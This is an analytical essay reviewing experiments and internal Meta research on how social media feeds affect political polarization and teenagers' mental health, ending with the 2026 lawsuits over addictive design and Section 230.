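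Guess and colleagues also removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Facebook's internal research on reshares gave good reason to expect an effect. These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions. The clearest effect on the users was that they knew less about the news, presumably because accurate stories had disappeared along with false ones.

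Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea that people grow hostile because they hear mainly from their own side. In a study of 23,377 American adults, they demoted everything posted by friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning for half the participants and used the other half as a comparison group. The share of the treated group's feed that came from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent. Posts from the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, and posts from sources on neither side rose by more. Treated users also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they did see.

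None of the eight political attitudes that the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably. The sample was large enough for them to rule out, with high confidence, effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers ordinarily vary) in either direction. Seven of the eight estimates, including the one for affective polarization, were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

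The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues was a good test of the echo chamber idea but a much weaker test of hostile content. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw, or about one fewer a day out of roughly 260. Nyhan and colleagues also note that politics takes up little of the typical feed, that Facebook is a small part of most people's information diet, and that opinions are hard to shift in the middle of a presidential election. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and the harm from increasing it might be greater than the benefit from reducing it.

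### How Meta presented the results

When the papers came out, Clegg (2023) gave Meta's interpretation in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. He wrote that the papers added to a growing body of research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarization, though he acknowledged that the questions were not fully settled. But hardly anyone had argued that Facebook's features alone divided Americans, and a study could find that they contributed substantially without contradicting him. He also generalised from three changes to "key features", although nobody had tested, for example, a feed that gave less weight to comments.

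Just Security's *The Meta Studies* accused Meta of "corporate spin". The researchers' statements were narrower than Clegg's. Guess said he and his colleagues had found limited evidence that the changes affected people's attitudes and behaviour off the platform. Brendan Nyhan said the findings suggested that certain proposed remedies might be less promising than some people had hoped. A remedy can fail even if the product contributes to the harm, because it may change the wrong thing or come too late.

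Clegg had a case against some of his critics, who had asserted for years that echo chambers and resharing drive polarization. Nyhan and colleagues wrote that their findings "challenge popular narratives" that blame echo chambers for the problems of American democracy. The results are much stronger evidence against those explanations than in favour of Facebook's ranking as a whole.

### The altered comparison feed

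In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the comparison group had not seen Facebook's ordinary feed for the whole experiment. Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ranking around the election, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

Guess and colleagues had found that the ranked feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which suggested that ranking protected users from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues examined separate Meta data on views of news stories and found that the untrustworthy share of those views fell by about 24 percent in a period that began on election day and overlapped with the experiment. Much of the ranked feed's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary measures. The comparison is rough because the two teams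 defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates do not match exactly.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The journal Science still ran an editorial with the new criticism because its editors wanted a more prominent caveat on the original conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted on Slashdot as *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

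The criticism from Bagchi and colleagues makes the finding on polarization harder to apply to normal times. It does not overturn the finding, because they did not measure how anyone felt about the other party. If Facebook's ordinary ranking raises hostility and the emergency version raised it less, the experiment would have understated the effect of a chronological feed. The other two experiments ran in the same months and have the same problem. It may be worst for the reshare experiment, since the emergency limit on deep reshares made the comparison feed more like the one being tested.

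Platforms do not register changes to their algorithms in advance, as researchers do with their experiments. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could therefore improve its feed during a study and change it back afterwards. Nobody has shown that Meta did this, and it had obvious reasons unrelated to the research to change its feed during that election.

Some critics have also questioned the academics' independence. González-Bailón and Lazer, two of the researchers on the 2020 project, agreed in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025) that companies have too much power over access to data, but rejected the charge that they had let their industry partners control how variables were coded. The record mostly supports them. The lead academics had the final word on the analysis and the text. They relied on Facebook's internal software to classify users as liberal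 or conservative, but compared its labels with what users said about themselves.

Even a perfect study of the 2020 feed would soon have been out of date. The political scientist Kevin Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a far more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok. The chronological feed experiment on Instagram therefore tested the removal of a ranking system that the company had already replaced by the time the paper appeared.

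### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Tucker and Allen (2025) observe in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that field experiments like these usually need the platform's cooperation, which platforms rarely give. They were commenting on a study that did not need it, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which Science published in revised form in 2025. The researchers asked volunteers to install a browser extension. It intercepted each volunteer's X feed and sent it to the researchers' server, which reordered the posts before they appeared on the screen.

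The researchers targeted hostility directly, using a language model to check each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to working across party lines. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants ordinarily saw. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least some politics completed the ten-day study. The researchers changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, they pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones for another, and each group had its own comparison group.

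People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more hostile posts felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so either effect might be tiny. But two separate experiments with opposite changes moved feelings in opposite directions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

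The two effects were about the same size, even though the first group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than its comparison group and the second saw only 23 percent more. The added posts all agreed with the user's own politics, which may have made them more powerful. The similarity may also be noise, since the intervals are wide.

Piccardi and colleagues equate their effects with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it could wrongly suggest that the effects last. They asked people how they felt the day after the experiment ended, and a change that appeared within a week may fade just as quickly. By then, the effects on anger and sadness found in surveys inside the feed were no longer significant.

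The experiment shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party, and that a ranking change can reduce the effect. The change did not significantly reduce users' time on X or their likes and reposts, so it may do little harm to a platform's business, though a larger study might still find a small drop in engagement. The experiment did not test whether X's own ranking makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would, because the researchers altered the ranked feed and did not switch it off.

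### Switching X's ranking on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranked feed with its chronological one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the two. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm.

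Switching between the chronological and ranked feeds did not change affective polarization. The combined measure of hostility and party loyalty moved by less than 0.005 standard deviations whichever way people switched. But switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved political opinions to the right, and switching the other way did not move them back. People who switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime (interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably (1.8 to 13.0).

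The most likely explanation is that the ranked feed changed which accounts people followed. X's ranking showed users more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organisations. People new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and would have kept seeing those activists' posts if they had later returned to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Guess and colleagues found so little in 2020 because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed by the time researchers turned it off. This explanation is not certain, because people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways that also affect how they react to new posts.

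This is a serious objection to using the 2020 results as evidence that ranking has no political effects. It does less to support the view that ranking raises affective polarization, since switching on X's algorithm did not raise it either. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. If that pattern is real, the algorithm moved them further from Democrats on those issues without making either side like the other less.

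Gauthier and colleagues think the same mechanism may explain why deactivation studies, in which people leave a platform completely, have found political effects where the chronological experiment found none. A 2018 study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In their larger study of the 2020 election, published in 2024, leaving Facebook lowered reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold they had set in advance. It is hard to infer much about ranking from either result, because a person who leaves Facebook also gives up its groups, advertisements, news and arguments with relatives.

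### Six months of different rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The team used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. It included Guess and Tucker, who had found no effect in 2020. The team held a competition for ranking ideas, chose three of the entries and added two of its own. Each of the 9,386 participants got one of the five new rankings or stayed on the platforms' usual ones.

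Two of the rankings favoured posts that scored well for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of the two also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A fourth favoured political posts that a language model predicted supporters of both parties would find valuable. The fifth added stories from 95 credible news outlets across the political spectrum.

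Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. If the rankings had no effect, a difference that large would arise less than one time in twenty, which is a lenient standard for a study with ten main outcomes. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, news knowledge and well-being did not change significantly. Still, all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the one that also demoted outrage (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044) each had a significant effect by itself.

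These numbers are much closer to those of 2020 than the papers' titles suggest. Nyhan and colleagues, whose title includes the words "not polarizing", could not rule out an effect of 0.03 standard deviations on all their measures, and Stray and colleagues, whose title is about reducing polarization, found an effect of that size. Both sets of results are consistent with reordering a person's feed having a slight effect on affective polarization. Stray and colleagues could not change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use happens, so a platform making the same changes could probably have a somewhat larger effect.

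Outsiders using a browser extension reduced polarization slightly, even without access to the platforms' full stock of posts. This makes it hard to deny that platforms have any control over polarization. It does little to challenge the weaker claim that social media is not the main cause.

On the altered feeds, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best one even for its own business. There is still reason to expect a conflict between business interests and reducing polarization on some platforms. Stray and colleagues cite work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who found that sensational posts on Twitter drew more engagement and that the political posts its algorithm recommended left users angry or sad. Piccardi and colleagues, however, found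 that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general got more than other posts.

Users also had slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, mainly the one that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes, both of which replaced some posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. This gives some support to the complaint Joel Kaplan made at Facebook that such projects are paternalistic. The ranking that demoted outrage reduced polarization without significantly worsening users' experiences, so the trade-off depends on the design.

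### What these experiments cannot detect

All of these studies compare people who live in the same country at the same time. A simple model shows what that leaves out. Suppose that a person's hostility towards the other party is

hostility = a × (own feed) + b × (everyone's feeds) + other influences

where a is the direct effect of what the person sees, and b is the indirect effect of what everyone else sees. The indirect effect would include politicians who write harsher speeches because anger spreads well online, and journalists who then report the speeches. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, and Nyhan and colleagues changed the feed for about one in 20,000 of them. No party rewrites its posts for so few people. Both groups in the experiment therefore experienced the same politicians and the same news, and the indirect effect cancelled out when the researchers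 compared them. They measured a, while a company that changes the ranking for everyone gets a + b.

Stray and colleagues expect the indirect effect to add to the benefit of a better ranking, because less polarized users share less polarizing material and people who post for a living adapt to whatever the feed rewards. The European parties that told Facebook they had become more negative after the 2018 ranking change described this kind of adaptation. Adaptation can also reduce the benefit, as Narayanan suspects it did after Facebook cut the weight on reshares in 2020. Without a measurement, neither critics who assume that the indirect effect is large nor companies that assume it is zero have evidence for it.

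Slow effects are also hard to detect. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year. Even if social media had caused all of that rise, which is very unlikely, and a better feed could reverse it at the same pace, three months of the better feed would lower polarization by only 0.15 degrees. An experiment like that of Piccardi and colleagues, with a margin of error of about two degrees either way, could not detect so small a change. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* similarly concludes that the 2020 studies were too short to test whether social media had contributed substantially to the nationwide growth in polarization. Their estimated effects were below 0.03 standard deviations, while polarization nationwide had grown by 1.1 standard deviations.

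The same analysis gives other reasons to doubt a substantial contribution, several of them from the history of polarization. Iyengar and colleagues reported that hostility began rising before social media existed and later grew most among the people least likely to use it. Seeing a feed cannot explain the hostility of people who don't have one, so social media could have contributed to their hostility only through the indirect effect. If that effect were large everywhere, polarization should have risen wherever social media spread, but it stayed flat or fell in many places in the nine-country comparison that Clegg often cited.

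This is strong evidence that social media is not the main cause of polarization, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Countries differ in their parties, broadcasters and electoral systems, and any of these differences could hide a contribution from Facebook. Older Americans who never go online still watch cable news, whose producers and guests do go online, so social media could influence them indirectly. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results differed by how long people had been on Facebook. This is some evidence against an effect that builds up slowly, but almost everyone in their study had already spent years in a country where many people used Facebook.

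A platform could measure more of the indirect effect by changing the ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen regions and not in others. Researchers with a browser extension cannot do this because they reach only volunteers. Even a regional experiment would miss part of the effect, since national politicians write the same posts for every region.

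## Instagram and teenagers: the company's own research

The feed experiments recruited adults and asked them mainly about politics. Meta itself did much of the research on Instagram and teenagers, and its staff could survey tens of thousands of users and match their answers to what they had seen and done in the app. The documents Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 include 19 internal studies of teenagers and well-being. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, summarises them and counts 70 separate recommendations. Lawyers suing Meta have since obtained many more documents, and the company agreed in August 2026 to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

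A 2018 study, one of the earliest, combined a survey of 20,000 American Facebook users with records of how they used the site. About 3 percent reported serious trouble with sleep, work or relationships that they blamed on Facebook and found hard to change. Among teenagers and young adults the figure was 4 to 6 percent. The researchers suggested giving people more control over notifications and interrupting sessions that users felt they had lost control of.

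In March 2021 another team reported that some subjects on Instagram, including fashion, beauty and pictures that emphasise women's bodies, tended to make people feel worse about their own bodies. Such subjects filled about a third of what teenage girls saw. People compared their bodies mostly with those in posts from top accounts, and girls saw five posts from these accounts for every one from a friend. That ratio depends both on whom girls choose to follow and on how Instagram ranks posts.

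### The "one in three" slide

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal quoted the headline of an internal slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The slide came from a November 2019 presentation on "hard life moments", based on a survey of 22,410 Instagram users aged 13 and over in the United States, Japan, Brazil, Indonesia, Turkey and India.

Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the presentation with the company's comments, explains how the survey worked. Each person said whether, in the past 30 days, they had experienced each of six randomly chosen problems, on Instagram or anywhere else. Anyone who said yes at least once then got follow-up questions about one of the problems they had reported, including how Instagram had affected it. The five possible answers ranged from "made it a lot better" to "made it a lot worse", and the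 researchers combined the two "worse" answers. Fewer than 150 teenage girls across all six countries answered the follow-up on body image.

The figure therefore covers teenage girls who used Instagram, had recently struggled with body image, and answered that follow-up. About a third of them said Instagram had made the problem worse, 22 percent said it had made it better, and 45.5 percent said it had made no difference. These results can't be read as the share of all teenage girls, or of all girls on Instagram, who felt this way.

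The one-in-three figure is also imprecise because there were so few respondents. Even in a random sample of 150, chance could easily move it up or down by 7 or 8 percentage points. Chance could also explain the gap between the share of girls who said "worse" and the share who said "better".

But Facebook had bigger surveys. In April 2020 its researchers reported on 36,000 teenagers in the United States, Britain and India. Among the girls, 37 percent said other people's Instagram posts often or very often made them feel worse about their appearance or body. A similar question in a survey of 50,590 people in ten countries, reported in February 2021, also produced a figure of 37 percent for teenage girls. These percentages cover all the girls who answered, whether or not they already had a body image problem. The famous number was weak, but these surveys gave the company stronger evidence for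 something close to what many readers took that number to mean.

### Meta's rebuttal

Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, replied to the Journal within two weeks in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). She pointed out that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who reported body image problems, and stressed that body image was the exception. For each of the other 11 problems on the slide, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Among those who had felt lonely, 51 percent said better and 13 percent said worse. She also wrote that "studying these big societal issues and what impacts them is nuanced and complex".

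Some of the disagreement was about denominators. The Journal had reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 6 percent of Americans and 13 percent of Britons traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury answered that this was about 1 percent of all the teenagers in the survey. Both figures are correct, and 1 percent of Instagram's teenage users would still be a very large number of people. The company and its critics also described nearly the same result in different ways. Critics quote the company's finding that one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves, while Raychoudhury wrote that eight in ten American teenagers said it made them feel better or had no effect.

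The company objected mainly to the word "make". In its comments on the slides, it called the headline's causal language "myopic" because the survey had only asked people what they thought Instagram did to them. In the second set of slides, Facebook added that a survey of Instagram users alone cannot show whether they differ from teenagers who don't use it. The main objection is a good one, but it applies equally to the 11 problems on which Instagram did well. If a girl cannot reliably tell whether Instagram worsened her body image, she cannot reliably tell whether it eased her loneliness either. Raychoudhury nevertheless wrote that the slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens who are struggling".

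The researchers who had done the work were unhappy with the rebuttal. Lawyers for American school districts quoted some of their messages in a November 2025 court brief (Lieff Cabraser, 2025). One employee who wrote two 2019 presentations complained that the company was "absolutely throwing us under the bus". Another understood why Meta had to contest the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility internally for bad experiences "that we absolutely could do more to limit". That employee separated the cause claim from the control claim, and thought Meta had a defence only against the first.

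### Project Daisy

Meta also ran an experiment on like counts. Many teenagers told its researchers that they worried about how many likes their posts would get, and some deleted posts that got too few. The experiment, called Project Daisy, hid the like counts on other people's posts but let users see the counts on their own. From mid-November to late December 2019, 12 percent of Instagram's monthly users had this version. In a parallel test, researchers surveyed users before the change and again three and seven weeks later. Meta also ran smaller tests on Facebook, but only in Australia.

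| | Instagram | Facebook (Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | down 1.0 percent (± 0.9) | no clear change (± 2.3) |
| Clicks on advertisements | down 0.9 percent (± 0.3) | down 0.4 percent (± 0.3) |
| Teenagers | cared less about likes | worried less about others judging their posts |
| Older users | cared less about likes | worried little about likes to begin with |
| Drawback | harder to tell which posts were popular | the same |
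| Outcome | optional setting from May 2021 | Meta dropped the project |

Instagram users with the new version, which hid like counts, compared their counts with other people's less often, and more of them saw benefits for themselves and others. But a later internal analysis found that hiding the counts had reduced negative social comparison by only 2 percent overall. The change cost the company 1 percent of Instagram's revenue, which is a small share but a lot of money. Users as a whole also opened the app less and spent less time in it. Teenagers gave fewer likes and comments but did not significantly reduce their time in the app.

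The research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram. It admitted that the findings did not strongly support this and called the decision "a judgment call". The team cited enthusiastic reactions from policymakers, journalists and academics as a reason to launch. The planned launch in March 2020 did not happen. A later document gave the options of launching with adjustments or blocking the project because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released the feature 14 months late, and it was off by default. The company explained that some people found hidden counts beneficial and others found them annoying.

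The Harvard paper criticises that choice because teenagers in the test had seen benefits for themselves and those around them, and some of them would not have turned the setting on. It also questions the decision to drop the project on Facebook, where teenagers had reacted much as they did on Instagram but made up only about 5 percent of users. The paper suggests that commercial interests prevailed, and the revenue targets partly support this. But users had complained that they could no longer tell which videos were worth watching, and even a company with no interest in advertising might have hesitated to impose the setting on everyone for a 2 percent improvement.

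The case against optional settings is stronger for two other tools described in the school districts' brief. "Take a Break" suggests that a user stop after a long session, and "Quiet Mode" silences notifications. According to the brief, 0.45 percent of users adopted Take a Break and 0.26 percent of Instagram users adopted Quiet Mode. Staff had predicted that more than 99 percent of teenagers would not use Take a Break, and leadership did not let the team test a version that was on by default. Meanwhile, Meta announced that more than 90 percent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Both figures can be true, but at the brief's adoption rate, 90 percent of those who set the reminders would be about four in every thousand users.

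### The cosmetic-surgery filters

In 2019 Instagram temporarily banned filters that mimic facial plastic surgery. When executives later discussed lifting the ban, the teams responsible for policy, communications and well-being wanted to keep it while they gathered more data on possible harm to teenage girls, according to emails quoted by The Express Tribune (2026). Nick Clegg warned that critics would "rightly" accuse the company of putting growth over responsibility if it lifted the ban.

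Meta had also consulted 18 outside experts, all of whom raised concerns, as a plaintiff's lawyer pointed out in a 2026 trial (Education Week, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg decided to allow the filters, but Meta would not make or recommend them itself. Accounts differ on whether Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, agreed. The Harvard paper lists him among the executives who supported disabling the filters, but in the emails shown in court he sided with Zuckerberg. He may have changed his mind.

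Zuckerberg has given two reasons for not removing the filters altogether, one about the company's role and the other about whether the filters cause harm. He testified that removing them altogether would have been "paternalistic", according to Fortune (2026). In a deposition for a different case, also reported by Fortune (2026), he said that none of the anecdotal examples had convinced him that the filters would clearly be harmful.

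Meta could keep the filters off Instagram, since a ban was already in force, and he did not claim otherwise. His point about evidence has some merit, because expert concern is not a measurement of harm. But the teams that wanted to keep the ban were asking for time to collect the evidence he found lacking. Meta could also have run an experiment, as it had with like counts, by withholding the filters from a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. He was entitled to put free expression ahead of an uncertain risk, but that is a value judgement that better data might not have changed.

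### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed a deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who kept using the apps. They would combine surveys with usage records from the apps and participants' phones, and measure well-being, polarization, news consumption and daily social life. They thought their design was "of much higher quality" than the outside research.

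The known result comes from a pilot for this study. According to a September 2020 presentation quoted in the school districts' brief, people who gave up Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The brief does not include the number of participants, their ages or the size of the effects. The result is therefore evidence about Facebook users in general, and only indirect evidence about teenagers on Instagram.

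Meta ended the project, explaining internally that bad press about the company had biased what participants reported. Some staff disagreed. Clegg asked whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect, and a researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee wondered how it would look "if the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak", and compared this with tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept this to themselves.

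The tobacco remark expressed a worry about what might happen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers added that this "is exactly what Meta did". They also allege that the company lied to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if increased use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered no to both. The pilot does not prove that answer false, because it did not single out teenage girls. But the senators had asked what Facebook was able to find out, and by then its researchers had surveyed tens of thousands of teenagers and matched other users' survey answers to their activity. It is hard to see why they could not have looked for a correlation.

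Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management. The internal documents behind the brief were not public when Reuters published its report, so outsiders could not check the quotations in context. According to Fast Company, Stone added on social media that the disappointment was over the study's failure to overcome "expectation effects", in which people's beliefs about a thing influence how they experience it.

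Expectation effects are a problem for this kind of research. Participants know they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it makes people miserable may report feeling better after leaving. But every deactivation study has this weakness, and Meta's researchers would have known about it when they designed theirs. The weakness calls for caution in interpreting the result, but it is a poor reason to withhold the result. Meta did not stop all such research, however. It took part in the academic deactivation experiments during the 2020 election, whose results on mood came out in 2025 and were also slightly unfavourable to the company.

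### The outside evidence

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known scientific critic of social media. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) sets out seven lines of evidence, from teenagers' testimony to experiments. *Mountains of Evidence*, their After Babel post about that review, separates two questions that people often confuse: whether social media is reasonably safe for an adolescent who uses it in the ordinary way, and whether its spread in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety that followed.

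They answer no to the first question and, with less confidence, yes to the second. Besides depression, their case on safety includes bullying, sexual extortion and exposure to content about self-harm, which many teenagers report directly. A teenager who has been blackmailed over a photograph has been harmed regardless of the national depression rate, although the blackmailer is mainly to blame.

The evidence on depression and anxiety is less clear. In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, has argued that the causation may often run the other way, because young people who are already struggling may use the platforms more, or differently. A committee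 of the US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that the published research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. In The Atlantic's *No One Knows Exactly What Social Media Is Doing to Teens* (2024), Orben said part of the difficulty is that the science has not been precise enough, and the article summarises the research as showing that the effects depend a lot on the person.

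Haidt and Rausch reply that several widely cited studies found little because they averaged too much together. Such studies may combine social media with all other screen use, girls with boys, and depression with general well-being. The associations are larger for girls who use social media heavily. The criticism of the averages is fair, but it does not answer Odgers, because girls who are already depressed might use social media more.

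Experiments avoid that problem. The most useful recent summary is a 2025 meta-analysis by Burnell and colleagues of studies in which people cut back on social media for a sustained period. According to After Babel, their well-being improved by about 0.22 standard deviations on average. An improvement of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 59th.

The largest experiment, the 2020 election study, found a much smaller effect. It recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid more than a quarter of them to stay off the platform for six weeks. Those who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram figure would put the average person who left ahead of about 52 percent of the comparison group. Reason magazine took this as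 a sign that social media does little harm to its users, and noted that eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta. The comparison group had also left for one week, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. Suppose that Instagram lowers the well-being of one girl in ten by half a standard deviation, a substantial amount, and does not affect the other nine. The average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, about the same as in the large experiment. A tiny effect on everybody would produce the same average. But exploratory results from the Instagram experiment suggest that the benefit of leaving was concentrated among women under 25. The participants were adults, so the experiment could not show how leaving would affect a 14-year-old girl.

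Haidt and Rausch argue that an effect of 0.22 is far from trivial because researchers have linked childhood maltreatment to increases in depression and anxiety of about the same size. This comparison is misleading because effects of equal size are not necessarily equally serious harms. The maltreatment figures describe a lasting difference between people who were abused or neglected as children and people who were not, while the experiments mostly measure how volunteers feel some weeks after changing a habit.

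The second question, about the historical rise, is harder still. Rachel Curran, a Meta executive, told Canadian members of parliament that recent research did not support the idea that digital technology was behind the trends, and had not ruled out economic instability, substance use and academic pressure (openparliament.ca has the transcript). Meta now adds that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with major depressive episodes fell from 21 percent in 2021 to 15 percent in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. This is evidence against any theory in which more social media always means more depression. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and recovery from the pandemic could hide continuing harm from social media. Other causes could also explain why depression and social media use rose together in the early 2010s, so that rise is weak evidence for Haidt.

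Meta also set an internal goal to get academics to "disavow" Haidt, according to unredacted documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. This reflects badly on Meta, but Haidt could still be wrong about the historical trend.

### Which of Meta's claims survive

The internal research weakens the control claim most. Meta could hide like counts, ban a kind of filter, and decide whether a reminder was on by default. It had measured a benefit from hiding like counts. Nobody knows how much all the available changes would achieve together, because Meta tested some of them one at a time and others not at all.

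The denial that Instagram causes harm is weaker than it was before 2021. Many girls say Instagram makes them feel worse about their bodies, and people often feel somewhat better after leaving social media, so it is no longer reasonable to say that Instagram harms no teenager's mental health. It is still unclear whether it harms the average teenager by more than a little, and whether it caused much of the rise in depression. The internal surveys cannot settle these questions because they record what teenagers believed about Instagram, and Mercury stopped before the month-long comparison that might have helped.

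Research cannot refute the remit claim, because no survey can show how much a company should restrict its users for their own good. But the objection that such restrictions are paternalistic is much weaker when the users are 13. Adults routinely restrict what children of that age may do, often on less evidence than Meta had about body image. Parents could not weigh Meta's findings because the company had kept them to itself.

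## The 2026 trials and settlement over addictive design

In 2026 lawyers showed juries much of Meta's internal research, first in Los Angeles and Santa Fe and later in Oakland. Researchers had mostly studied how social media affects the average teenager, but courts decide narrower questions. They must determine whether a company breached a duty and whether the breach contributed to a particular person's injury or, when a state sues, whether the company misled the public or harmed the community. Few earlier plaintiffs reached a jury, because judges dismissed their suits under Section 230.

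### Suing over the design

The plaintiffs responded to Section 230 by leaving users' posts out of the complaint. They accused the companies of designing their products carelessly, with features such as autoplay and endless scrolling that make it hard for a child to stop, and of failing to warn families about the risks. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately sued Meta over its conduct in "designing and maintaining its products" rather than as a publisher. The failure-to-warn claim avoids Section 230 more easily than the design claim, because a company can add a warning without removing or reordering any posts.

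The families blame the app's design for a child's compulsive use, regardless of who wrote the posts. Erling Larsen made a similar argument in his case against General Motors, in which he blamed the car's design for his injuries no matter who had caused the crash.

The leading precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and the parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash said it encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously in the hope of a reward from the app. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not protect Snap from liability for the predictable consequences of its own design. This was a fairly easy case because the filter did not show anyone else's posts. An endless feed is a harder case because it can't hold a child's attention without other people's posts.

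In late 2023, two judges in California ruled on which claims over the platforms' design could go ahead. Carolyn Kuhl, in the state court in Los Angeles, allowed negligence claims to proceed. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in the federal court in Oakland, ruled on each alleged defect separately. She let the plaintiffs sue over weak parental controls, poor age checks and the lack of tools for users to limit their own time on the platforms. But she held that Section 230 protected ranking algorithms, endless feeds and the absence of a default time limit, because changing these would mean publishing fewer posts or different ones.

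Some state courts have since ruled more favorably for plaintiffs. Nevada's Supreme Court allowed a suit over TikTok's addictive features to proceed in 2025, reasoning that it concerned a duty to provide a reasonably safe app. Massachusetts' highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not automatically shield companies from claims about how they design their products, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

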